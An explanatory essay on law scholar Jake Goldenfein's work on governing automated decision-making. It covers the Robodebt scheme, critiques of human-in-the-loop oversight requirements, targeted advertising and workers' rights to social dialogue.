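# Jake Goldenfein on the governance of automated decision-making

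## Who Jake Goldenfein is and what problem his work addresses

Jake Goldenfein is a law and technology scholar at Melbourne Law School in Australia. He studies how law governs decisions that software makes or helps to make, particularly who is responsible for them. When a government department or a company hands part of its decision-making to a computer system, it splits work that one official might once have done among the people who write the rules, those who supply the data, the staff who handle the output, and sometimes the person the decision affects. This can make it hard to tell whose decision it was when the result is wrong.

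When his first book, *Monitoring Laws*, came out in 2019, Goldenfein was a lecturer at Swinburne Law School and a postdoctoral researcher at the Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York campus. He moved to Melbourne Law School in 2020 and is now an associate professor there. According to Melbourne Law School's *Associate Professor Jake Goldenfein*, he works on platform regulation, data governance, digital surveillance and the governance of automated decisions. His newer grants point towards the trade in data for AI. One project, "Monetising Data - The Growth and Governance of AI Dataset Markets", is dated 2027 in the University of Melbourne's *A/Prof Jake Goldenfein*.

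*Monitoring Laws* is a history of government profiling, from the invention of photography to computer vision software that tries to infer personality and behaviour from images. In his *Book Announcement* on the AoIR mailing list for internet researchers, Goldenfein described an underlying tension between privacy and data protection law, which treats individuals as the ones who define who they are, and profiling systems, which treat them as statistical patterns of behaviour. One chapter of the book deals with attempts to build legal limits into machine learning so that software analyses people more "fairly" and more explainably. Goldenfein thought such limits necessary, but saw a risk that data scientists and the companies behind them might end up deciding what counts as a fair calculation and what kind of information counts as an explanation.

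He pursues these questions as a Chief Investigator, one of the senior researchers, at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), named for the Australian Research Council, a federal research funder. The centre brings together people from the humanities and the social and technological sciences. It is based at RMIT University in Melbourne and has nodes at eight other Australian universities, according to QUT's *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence*. When the government announced the centre, UNSW (2019) put its budget at A$71.1 million, with A$31.8 million to come from the federal government over seven years and A$39.3 million, in cash and in kind, from universities and partner organisations, including Google Australia, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the Australian Red Cross and Volvo.

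### What automated decision-making is

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make all or part of a decision. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) states that most federal systems in Australia follow relatively simple rules. It gives the example of a program that calculates a person's rate of payment from a formula in legislation. A familiar commercial example is credit scoring, in which a lender's software turns an applicant's income and repayment history into a score and the lender uses that score to grant or refuse the loan. Some systems of this kind follow rules that people wrote in advance, while others use machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones.

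How much of a decision is automated doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. In full automation, no person acts between the program's output and its effect on the applicant. Australian law has allowed this in social security since 2001, under a provision that lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. In decision support, the program may recommend an outcome, make a preliminary assessment or gather some of the facts, but a person takes the final step. For example, a lender has automated the decision if its software refuses every applicant below a certain score, but not if a loan officer reads the score and then decides.

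The line is harder to draw in practice. If the program has already established the facts, the official who signs may have very little left to decide, so knowing who took the last step isn't enough to know who settled the outcome. The department acknowledges in its paper that automated fact-finding can influence the human decision that follows. Among the risks of ADM, it lists officials losing their skills and relying on the system by default. Administrative law, the law on how government must make its decisions, applies whether a program or an official takes the last step.

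### Robodebt

Robodebt is the standard Australian example of what can go wrong. It is the popular name for a federal government scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, which began with pilots in 2015, went online in full in September 2016 and closed on 30 June 2020. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme and dealt with recipients, shared responsibility for it with the Department of Social Services, which administered the law on entitlements. The tax office supplied the data.

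For years before Robodebt, officials had compared tax records with welfare records to find recipients whose employers reported more income than the recipients had declared. They treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, require the employer to give exact payment details. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to contain a real overpayment. Under Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years alone. These figures come from the overview of the official inquiry's report, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces.

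In the new process, software compared the two sets of records and, where they differed, the department sent the recipient a letter telling them to go online and explain. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the employer's stated period, often a whole year. In any fortnight where this average exceeded what the person could earn on a full benefit, the system treated the excess benefit as an overpayment. The department then demanded the money back, at first with a 10 per cent penalty.

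Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then loses the job and lives on a benefit for the second half, correctly declaring no income. The employer reports $26,000 for the year. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 in each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. It then counts $1,000 of undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights and calculates a debt the person does not owe.

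Under the Social Security Act, entitlement depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Officials could properly use an average only where other evidence, such as the recipient confirming a steady wage, showed that it matched real earnings. They also had reason to distrust averaging before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Department of Human Services' own analysis in 2014 compared averaged debts with debts that staff calculated by hand, and found that just over 95 per cent of them differed.

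The software did what its designers intended, using simple arithmetic. The more consequential change was to the burden of proof. According to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022), the scheme moved the calculation from staff to an algorithm and the job of checking it from staff to the citizens concerned. Recipients had to document earnings from as long as five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Only about 40 per cent of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, which meant that most people would not respond and would have their earnings averaged. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those the online system had reviewed,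 according to the overview in barnoldlaw.

The scheme then grew. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews in the first online phase and 928,751 in the next two, so about four in five came after the faults had been widely reported. The 2022 report *Accountability and justice* gives an estimate of $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people.

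The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry under Commissioner Catherine Holmes, delivered its report on 7 July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme. The government had budgeted to save $4.772 billion. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Commission's figures, the government saved about $406 million and spent about $971 million on running the scheme and winding it back, a net loss of $565 million. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government.

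The most instructive findings for Goldenfein's problem concern how responsibility moved between institutions. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Officials in Human Services responded by removing the word "averaging" from the proposal, and Cabinet approved a document stating that the way overpayments were calculated would not change. The Commonwealth later argued that the tax office did not have to be certain what Human Services did with its data. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, put substantial weight on an assurance of legality from the head of Social Services, who had taken no steps to find out whether it was true. In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn individual decisions, held that averaged tax data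 could not prove a debt. Human Services neither appealed nor applied the reasoning to anyone else, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, other recipients had no way of knowing about it. Each successful review set aside one person's debt. The Commission concluded that the failure was systemic and that individual review "could make no impression" on it.

The Royal Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and it found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. This conduct would have been wrong without any automation, so the way automation scatters responsibility does not explain everything that went wrong. Who must answer for the conduct was still at issue in March 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) published a report on its investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

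Automation let a bad rule run on a scale that compliance officers could never have reached, with nobody looking at the individual file. The Commission regarded the removal of "the human element" as a key factor in the harm, but Robodebt gives some reason to doubt that the obvious remedy, putting people back into the process, would have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases and still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not reply. After the online system failed, the department brought in large numbers of contract and labour-hire workers to deal with recipients, but they had no power to change the rule, and between 2017 and 2020 the department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of its debt calculations.

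### The project on decision responsibility

Goldenfein leads a research project at the centre that starts from the same doubt. ADM+S's project description, *Humans, Machines, and Decision Responsibility*, observes that people often respond to worries about automated decisions by calling for them to be "re-humanised", and that regulators have turned this call into two requirements. One is a "human in the loop", a person who takes part between the system's output and its effect. The other is an explanation of why the system produced its output. Both are central to risk-based regulation of AI, in which the legal duties attached to a system grow with the danger of its use.

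The researchers grant that the two requirements are intuitively appealing, but point to empirical work showing their limits. The person in the loop sometimes acts as a rubber stamp, and focusing on that person draws accountability away from where the decision was really made. Explanations are sometimes of little use to the official making a decision or the person it affects, and they may distract both from the more important question of why anyone is making such decisions at all.

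Robodebt shows both the value and the limits of explanations. The debt notices gave none, and the Commission found that no one could understand how the department had arrived at its figures. A single sentence such as "we spread your annual pay evenly over the year" would have let many recipients see the mistake. But even an accurate account of the arithmetic would not have told them that the department's partner agency had legal advice against it. The case is consistent with the project description's modest claim that explanations sometimes fail.

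The project's researchers want to know what people actually do in automated decision systems, what they can do there, and what their role should be. They are also investigating how the systems should explain themselves, or be explained by others, to the people involved, and how authority, responsibility and even the idea of what counts as "a decision" are divided and redistributed among humans, machines and organisations. They plan to study empirically how decisions are made in different settings. The project covers news and media, social services, transport and health, and its team has fifteen members from seven Australian universities.

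ADM+S describes the project as active and lists no publications from it, so its doubts about human oversight and explanation rest, for now, on others' research. Goldenfein's closest published work is a 2026 book chapter on human oversight, "Lost in the Loop: Who Is the 'Human' of the Human in the Loop?"

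## Human oversight and who is responsible for a decision

In the title of "Lost in the Loop", Goldenfein asks which human people mean when they call for a human in the loop. The chapter came out in July 2026 in *Global Governance by Data*, an open-access collection on how algorithms are changing regulation around the world. His question is fair because the phrase covers very different jobs. As the legal scholar Melanie Fink explains in a conversation summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), the human might be an engineer who works on a system during training, a civil servant who reviews its outputs one by one, or someone who can stop the system.

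### What European law expects of the human

Two European rules show how different these jobs can be. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by statute or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

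Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The Act classes most software for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily), override an output and stop the system. But the article doesn't require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect.

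Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two kinds of human oversight, which they describe as a gate and a switch. If a bank's software can't refuse a loan until an officer approves the refusal, the officer is a gate, or "in the loop". If the software sends the refusal unless someone vetoes it in time, that person is a switch, or "on the loop". They note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for a gate, and they argue that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a switch and an overseer who is prepared and able to use it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

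A company can try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process and then saying that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) write in *Crediting Humans* that the rule has led to this kind of pro forma inclusion. The EU's Court of Justice made this workaround harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Züger and colleagues take this to mean that a process in which a person merely accepts the software's recommendation still counts as automated. The ruling also bears on Goldenfein's question of where a decision happens, because the court found that it can happen in another company's calculation, before the lender's staff act.

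### Goldenfein's argument

Goldenfein returns to the chapter's question in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, a 2026 conference abstract that cites the chapter. The steps below come from the abstract, and the chapter may put them differently.

Goldenfein begins with the reasons people have given for human oversight: it should make the system perform better, give human agency its proper value, and make clear who is responsible. He thinks the evidence is against all three. In his account, empirical studies consistently indicate that oversight does not improve performance and cannot subordinate automation to human agency. It also "improperly responsibilises humans", making people answer for outcomes they had little power over. He then asks why requiring oversight has become regulatory orthodoxy.

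Goldenfein doesn't think existing scholarship can answer this, because so much of it deals with oversight in general. Experimenters draw broad conclusions from highly stylised simulations, and philosophers and lawyers defend human agency without looking at real examples of automation. Other scholars borrow from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. In his view, these scholars ignore context, treat every example as equivalent, and then tell policymakers to devise a separate strategy for each system.

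Goldenfein's position can be read as a criticism that accounts of human oversight overlook the overseer's employment. This is an interpretation, but it follows from his remedy, which is to classify overseers by their organisation and working arrangements. A real overseer's workload, manager and contract may determine whether they can exercise the independent judgement that a generic overseer is assumed to bring to the machine. ADM+S likewise describes his project there as an attempt to move past "outdated understandings" of how decisions come about.

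Goldenfein relies on experiments to show that oversight doesn't improve performance, then criticises experimenters for generalising from artificial settings, which partly undermines his own evidence. He could instead use the weaker premise that nobody has shown that oversight reliably improves performance, since the popularity of the rule would still need explaining.

### The three legal forms and one refused loan

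Goldenfein divides legal requirements for oversight into three forms, in which the human is a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". He argues that the forms differ in the relationship they create between the overseer and the organisation that controls the automation, in how much agency they leave the human, and in their consequences for accountability. He doesn't say in the abstract who is liable under each form.

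Suppose a bank's software gives an applicant a score of 480, and the bank lends only to people with 500 or more. She would have passed, but her credit file wrongly shows a missed repayment.

When a person makes the final decision, a bank officer must sign every refusal. The officer can approve the application instead, and could find the mistake by telephoning the applicant. If the bank allows four minutes for each file and a manager questions every departure from the score, the officer probably won't call. The applicant's claim would normally be against the bank, which is responsible for what its staff do. Inside the bank, however, the refusal now has the officer's name on it, and the bank may cite the signature to argue that Article 22 does not apply.

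When the employee is a system operator, the software sends the refusal itself and the employee watches approval rates and error alerts on a screen. The operator can halt the whole system if refusals suddenly double, but has almost no power over this applicant's case, because one bad file among thousands won't show up. She could be refused her loan even if the operator did the job perfectly. The liability questions are whether the software company built controls that work, and whether the bank gave the job to someone with the training and authority to use them.

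With a supply chain input, the bank buys the human work from another company. A contractor's employee, who matches repayment records to names, has confirmed the wrong record. This employee has no direct tie to the bank, sees only part of the file and may not know that a loan depends on it. Liability for the error would depend partly on the contracts between the companies and partly on each company's duties under data protection law. The bank can blame the contractor, which can in turn blame the bank's instructions. The applicant may never learn that the contractor exists. Robodebt's labour-hire workers were in a somewhat similar position to the contractor's employee.

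### Oversight as a managerial instrument

Goldenfein argues that oversight rules survive because they are useful to organisations. He calls regulation that requires human oversight a "managerial instrument" that lets an organisation coordinate competing objectives. A bank, for example, wants to refuse loans quickly and cheaply, but it also has to comply with the law and wants to limit what it owes when a refusal turns out to be wrong. Careful review of every file would satisfy a regulator but cost a lot, while full automation is cheap but brings Article 22 into play. A rule that requires only that a human oversee the decision leaves managers to choose which human, on what contract and with how much time, so they can comply in whichever way best suits the bank.

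Others have described parts of this. In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people only rubber-stamp an otherwise automated process, and examines self-driving cars, border searches that use airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser ask whether it matters that humans merely appear to be in the loop. It could matter a good deal to a bank, because even an officer with no power over the decision may make refusals easier to accept. Züger and colleagues cite research in which people initially trusted decisions that involved a human more than fully automated ones.

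In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use theoretical computer science to distinguish trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of a process, and continuing interaction between person and machine. They connect these designs with legal and moral responsibility, and worry that the law may scapegoat a person whom the design gave little influence. Goldenfein adds the question of who chose the design and what they gained by it.

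The claim is plausible but hard to establish. That managers can use a rule to their advantage doesn't prove that they adopted a particular arrangement for that reason, or that the rule fails to protect anyone. To support the claim, Goldenfein's case studies would need evidence of how organisations chose between the available arrangements. The claim also applies much better to vague rules than to specific ones. The AI Act obliges an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the SCHUFA ruling makes a token signature less useful. If a regulator enforced such requirements, managers would have less discretion over how to arrange oversight.

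### Does oversight improve decisions?

Adding a competent person can make decisions worse. Suppose the bank's software gets 900 of every 1,000 applications right. An officer reviews them all, reversing 30 of the 100 wrong decisions and 45 of the 900 right ones. The officer is skilled, being six times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, but the number of correct decisions still falls from 900 to 885.

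More generally, let *a* be the share of decisions the software gets right, *w* the share of its wrong decisions that the overseer reverses, and *r* the share of its right decisions that the overseer reverses. For yes-or-no decisions, oversight raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*w* > *ar*. At 90 per cent accuracy, the overseer must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. At 60 per cent, one and a half times is the threshold. (This counts all mistakes equally. If wrongly refusing someone is much worse than wrongly lending to them, an overseer could do good while lowering the overall accuracy.)

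In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested how people use the power to intervene in a decision. In an online experiment, 292 participants with a prediction task chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and an equally accurate one from another participant. Some had to delegate the prediction completely, while others could adjust the recommendation they received. Participants preferred the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and being able to adjust its recommendations raised that preference by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, which is when intervention would have helped most, and human involvement made the resulting decisions less accurate.

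This supports Goldenfein's premise, and the extra uptake fits his suspicion that oversight has uses other than catching errors. But it is also the kind of stylised experiment he complains about, because online participants aren't trained for the job, can't telephone the applicant and aren't risking their careers. The result is good evidence that the power to adjust isn't enough by itself, but weaker evidence of how an experienced loan officer would act.

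Züger and colleagues, based mostly at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, studied lending through three rounds of desk research, roundtable discussions and expert interviews. They used these to model the people, organisations and software involved in a consumer credit decision, and then worked out what influences the humans in it. They propose adding two roles to the known ones for humans. The first is handling special cases, and the second is a broader version of the "resilience" role, in which people keep the process working when the system fails.

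The HIIG study doesn't refute Goldenfein, because it didn't compare lending decisions made with and without a human. It does give a reason to doubt that one average can settle the matter. An officer who adds nothing on 990 routine applications may be indispensable on the other ten. The applicant with the faulty credit file needs such an officer, who can help only if something marks her case as unusual. People can also disagree about what makes a decision good. Züger and colleagues write that a good credit decision, for a lender, is at least profitable, legally compliant and associated with low default rates, and that other standards, such as non-discrimination, may also matter.

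Fink usefully distinguishes between oversight of outputs, oversight of process and oversight for accountability. People are poor at checking whether an output is accurate, but they can provide procedural safeguards. A bank officer who hears an applicant out gives her something of value even if the bank's error rate stays the same. According to Universiteit Leiden, Fink also warns that an organisation sets civil servants up for failure if it makes them formally accountable when they lack the understanding or time to influence a decision.

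In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which Goldenfein cites, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) turn this into a set of conditions. An effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that meeting these conditions amounts to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If they are right, the officer with four minutes per file, who has the power but not the facts, is neither effective nor morally responsible for the refusal, even though the officer signed it. The bank could change this by giving the officer more time and access to the underlying records.

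Even well-equipped people may oversee these systems badly. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, points to overseers who lack competence or have harmful incentives. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2025), who monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, now describes many common assumptions about human oversight as overly optimistic, and warns that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes and should not deflect accountability. The fairest version of Goldenfein's premise is therefore that merely requiring oversight does not ensure better decisions.

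### What to regulate instead

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the closest to Goldenfein. Green surveyed 41 policies and sorted them into those that restrict "solely" automated decisions, those that require human discretion and those that require "meaningful" human input. He found two flaws. First, people cannot do the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies therefore give governments a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Green would shift the burden to the institution by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm.

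This supports Goldenfein's view that oversight rules can move blame away from the people who chose the system. Green sorts the rules by what a policy demands of the human, while Goldenfein sorts them by the overseer's place in an organisation. Green's remedy is also meant for governments, and public approval would be harder to apply to a bank choosing its lending software.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, are more hopeful about oversight. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' old habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness, assuming that the strengths of both will simply combine. Having a human and a machine work together also creates new problems, such as fading skills and misplaced trust. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers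 to decide what the human is for and then regulate the whole human-machine system.

Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a human might play. Some concern performance, such as correcting errors or taking over in an emergency. In others, a person gives reasons for a decision, protects the dignity of those it affects, slows the process down, or keeps a job. This limits what Goldenfein can conclude from poor accuracy, since a person there to slow a process down hasn't failed if the error rate stays the same. One of the nine is an accountability role, though, and Crootof and colleagues criticise putting people in place to absorb liability without proper training or explanation. Goldenfein cites their article, and his complaint about scholars who recommend a separate strategy for every system may be partly about work like theirs. They could reply that a hospital and a bank need different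 rules. His three forms might offer a middle ground if they recur across industries.

Baum and Laux share Goldenfein's impatience with "human in the loop" as a catch-all, and their gate and switch correspond roughly to his final decision-maker and system operator. But they classify people by causal position. A mandatory signature is a gate "however routine", so the officer with four minutes and the officer with an hour belong in the same category. Baum and Laux accept that overseers also need capacity, information and authority, while Goldenfein wants to know how the employer distributes these. His supply chain input does not fit clearly into their scheme, which focuses on people involved while a system is running and mostly leaves out earlier design choices and later audits.

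They add a distinction missing from his abstract, between people who form their own judgement alongside a machine and people who use its output to interpret the case. An officer who reads the application before seeing the score can disagree with it, but one who sees "480, refuse" first may interpret the rest of the file in that light. The second officer is then much less of an independent check, even with the same job title and contract.

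### The limits of explanations

If overseers often lack information, explaining the software's output to them seems the natural remedy, since an officer can hardly take responsibility for following a recommendation without knowing the reasons behind it. European law also gives explanations to the people whom decisions are about. The GDPR entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part that some high-risk systems played in a decision. Douglas (2025) connects such rights with the expectation in liberal democracies that decisions about matters like welfare and employment follow standard procedures and can be appealed.

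Goldenfein's project team doubts that explanations do as much as lawmakers hope, partly because people aren't good at telling a useful explanation from an empty one. In the 1970s the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people would let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier almost as readily for "because I have to make copies" as for a real reason, at least when the request was small. Psychologists call such empty reasons "placebic". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested the same idea with software. Participants had to work out the best age to start claiming US Social Security, with no explanations, placebic ones or "actionable" ones they could use. Those with actionable explanations understood the problem better than the other groups, but participants rated the placebic explanations just as satisfying. An organisation that asks people whether they liked an explanation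 may learn very little about whether it helped them.

The experiment also gives a reason not to dismiss explanations altogether, because the good ones worked. If the bank told the applicant that it refused her because of a missed repayment in March, she could dispute the record. She still wouldn't know why the bank set its cut-off at 500 or why it relies on that agency's files. These are closer to the questions that Goldenfein's team fears explanations will displace.

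The bank may not have the answers either. Goldenfein made a related point about government in a talk to information and privacy commissioners from Australia and New Zealand, reported in ADM+S's *Dr Jake Goldenfein invited to present on AI in government decision-making*. He discussed how AI software supply chains frustrate the rules on transparency and access to information. Those rules mostly apply to the public body that made the decision, while the people who know how the software works may work for a company several contracts away.

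## Automated decisions in advertising, work and surveillance

A government department generally needs a power in legislation to make a decision about someone, while a company can often rely on the person's agreement. Goldenfein's papers on commercial automation, most of them co-written, are largely about how many questions that agreement leaves unresolved.

### Advertising's two accounts of the human

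In *Managed Sovereigns* (2023), Goldenfein and Lee McGuigan, a media scholar at the University of North Carolina, study online behavioural advertising, in which platforms such as Google, Meta and Amazon use data about what people do to choose which advertisements to show them. They find that this business relies on two incompatible views of its customers. It treats a person who accepts a platform's terms as a "consumer" who knows what she wants, weighs the drawbacks and trades her data for a service. Once she has accepted, the platform treats her as a "user", a collection of habits and probabilities that it can steer.

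Long before the internet, advertisers claimed both that consumers think for themselves and that advertising can manage what they buy. In 1971 a vice president of the agency J. Walter Thompson assured the US Federal Trade Commission that "consumers are not sheep who loyally do as they are told". Decades earlier, the same agency had hired John B. Watson, the psychologist known as the father of behaviourism, who spread the idea that advertisers could predict and manage what people buy. Goldenfein and McGuigan argue that the industry needs both claims. Regulators have little reason to restrict advertising if it only informs people who make their own decisions, but clients pay for advertising that can change what people do.

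In a hypothetical example of this conflict, a woman joins a free social network and taps "Agree" on a privacy policy that mentions personalised advertising. Over the next month, the platform records that she scrolls late at night and lingers on videos about running. A shop that makes $40 on each pair of running shoes wants to reach her. The platform's software estimates a 1 per cent chance that she will buy if she sees the shop's advertisement at noon, and a 3 per cent chance at half past midnight, when people with similar habits tend to give in. Showing it to her is therefore worth about 40 cents to the shop at noon and $1.20 after midnight. She sees it after midnight, with an accurate notice that the sale ends in two hours, and buys the shoes.

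A platform's right to use a user's data depends on her having judged her own interests well when she tapped "Agree", but the platform profits by finding the moment when she is easiest to persuade. The meaning of "interests" also changes, from preferences she would recognise as hers to tendencies that software has inferred from her behaviour and other people's.

Goldenfein and McGuigan examine three bodies of law that might protect people tracked by online platforms, each based on a different idea of a person. The American system of "notice and choice" treats people as rational bargainers, so they have little to complain about if the privacy policy disclosed the tracking and the platform kept to the policy.

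European data protection law gives a platform user more control over her data. Goldenfein and his co-authors trace the law's idea of the person to a 1983 German constitutional case about a census, which established that people should be able to decide how others portray them. The user can obtain the data the platform holds about her, correct it and sometimes have it deleted. But the platform can infer her habits again from what she scrolls through the next day, and correcting a label from "marathon runner" to "beginner" mostly helps a shop target its advertising to her more accurately.

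Consumer protection law comes closest to reflecting how people behave, because courts have begun to accept that consumers have limited time, information and attention, which economists call bounded rationality. In 2021 Australia's consumer regulator won a case against Google over location settings on Android phones. Switching off the obvious control did not stop all the tracking, and users had to find a second control in another menu. The court heard evidence from behavioural economists on how people were likely to navigate the menus, and found that the design would mislead reasonable users. Goldenfein and McGuigan call this a sensible development, but it dealt only with the screen where people set their privacy preferences, not with what the platform does afterwards. The woman's advertisement was truthful, so this kind of law does little to regulate its timing.

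The two authors argue that the inconsistency is useful to the platforms. People in market societies widely accept that businesses should answer to what consumers choose (consumer sovereignty), and a platform can say its users chose to be there. A fairer consent screen makes that choice look sounder, which strengthens the case for whatever the platform does next. The authors say explicitly that they don't allege a conspiracy or think platforms have duped regulators.

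If they are right, better consent can't repair privacy rules built on individual consent. They want personalisation and targeted advertising to count as harms that consumer welfare measures can't capture. They don't want lawmakers to replace the rational consumer with a more realistic one, because regulators would still define harm by whether the market had served that consumer properly. They don't say what rule would make the law recognise those two practices as harms, which is the weakest part of the paper.

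A defender of the industry could argue that there is no contradiction, because people can be boundedly rational both when they read contracts and when they scroll, even if they read contracts more carefully. Goldenfein and McGuigan anticipate this objection and reply that the platform itself adjusts the bounds on users' rationality by deciding what people see, when they see it and how many steps it takes to refuse. They add that no existing privacy policy explains how the company turns people into bundles of predictions, and that no settings page lets users choose how intensively it manages them. This is a good answer for platforms as they are, but it would have less force against one that explained all this and still found willing users.

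It is also harder to show that the woman was harmed than that the platform was inconsistent, because she may be very happy with her shoes. Goldenfein and McGuigan concede that targeting may work less well than its sellers say. If so, some of the money comes from advertisers' belief that it works.

Economists have also criticised advertising in the terms the paper rejects. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that mixes entertainment with advertisements. Some of its users are fully rational, while others naively think the advertisements more informative than they are. Welfare is lower when the platform earns its money from advertising than when it charges a subscription, and the naive users suffer because the platform aims intense advertising at them. An economist can therefore allow for both kinds of user and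 still find harm by the ordinary measure of welfare. Goldenfein and his co-author could answer that a regulator who relies on that measure must approve of any manipulation that leaves people better off on balance, but a regulator who needs to win a case soon may still prefer the economists' approach.

### A right of social dialogue for workers

*Managed Sovereigns* compares accepting a platform's terms to signing an employment contract, in which a formally free worker agrees to take orders. The comparison is nearly literal in gig work, where a driver accepts an app's terms and software then allocates rides, sets pay and suspends drivers who underperform. This practice is known as algorithmic management. The companies argue that drivers aren't employees, and so lack employees' rights, because they choose their own hours.

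In *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, Clifford, Goldenfein, Jiménez and Richardson (2023) look to data protection law for a way around this problem. Article 22 of the GDPR protects anyone whose data a company processes, whatever their employment status, and no clause in an app's terms can remove its safeguards, such as the right to human intervention.

More ambitiously, Clifford and colleagues argue that Article 22 continues a tradition of industrial democracy. Germany's Works Council Law of 1920 gave elected councils a part in regulating working conditions, hiring and dismissal. The European Community's 1989 charter of workers' rights called for information, consultation and participation when employers introduced important new technology. Clifford and colleagues find a fuller continuation of this tradition in the Platform Work Directive, which the European Commission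 proposed in December 2021. The proposal required platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives, or the workers themselves where there were none, before introducing or substantially changing automated monitoring or decision systems. Workers could bring in an expert of their choice, and a platform with more than 500 workers in a country would pay, provided the cost was proportionate.

Suppose an app suspends any driver who cancels more than four rides in a week. A driver with an individual right to an explanation can learn that she cancelled five. With a right to review, she can ask someone to consider that two of the passengers were drunk and abusive, and perhaps get her account back. Social dialogue would let drivers as a group argue about the limit of four and whether cancellations for safety should count at all, ideally before the company switched the system on. Platform workers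 would be the first to have a right to social dialogue. The authors hope it will eventually become an "autonomous" right for anyone subject to automated decisions, whether or not they are at work.

They admit that the wording of Article 22 is a problem. In March 2021 an Amsterdam court ruled on claims that drivers for Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, had brought with the backing of a British drivers' union. It held that Uber's process for deactivating drivers was not solely automated, and that most of Ola's systems fell outside the article because people were involved or the effects were too slight. But it found that the article covered Ola's automated penalties and deductions, and ordered the company to tell drivers the main criteria behind them. In April 2023 an appeal court ruled for the drivers on several of the Uber deactivations and found the human involvement little more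 than symbolic. A right limited to "solely" automated decisions also leaves out a good deal of ordinary management. Collins and Atkinson (2023) point out in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain* that human managers sometimes use algorithms to rank job candidates or to select people for redundancy.

One can object that Article 22 is about individuals and does not mention negotiation. The Commission's own memorandum on the directive said the article focuses on individuals. Clifford and colleagues reply that the Amsterdam drivers acted together, and that other articles of the GDPR let organisations bring claims for individuals and let countries set workplace data rules through collective agreements. This shows that unions can help people enforce their rights, but it is less convincing as evidence that the GDPR already gives workers a say in how a system is designed.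 The argument is better read as a case for new legislation such as the directive.

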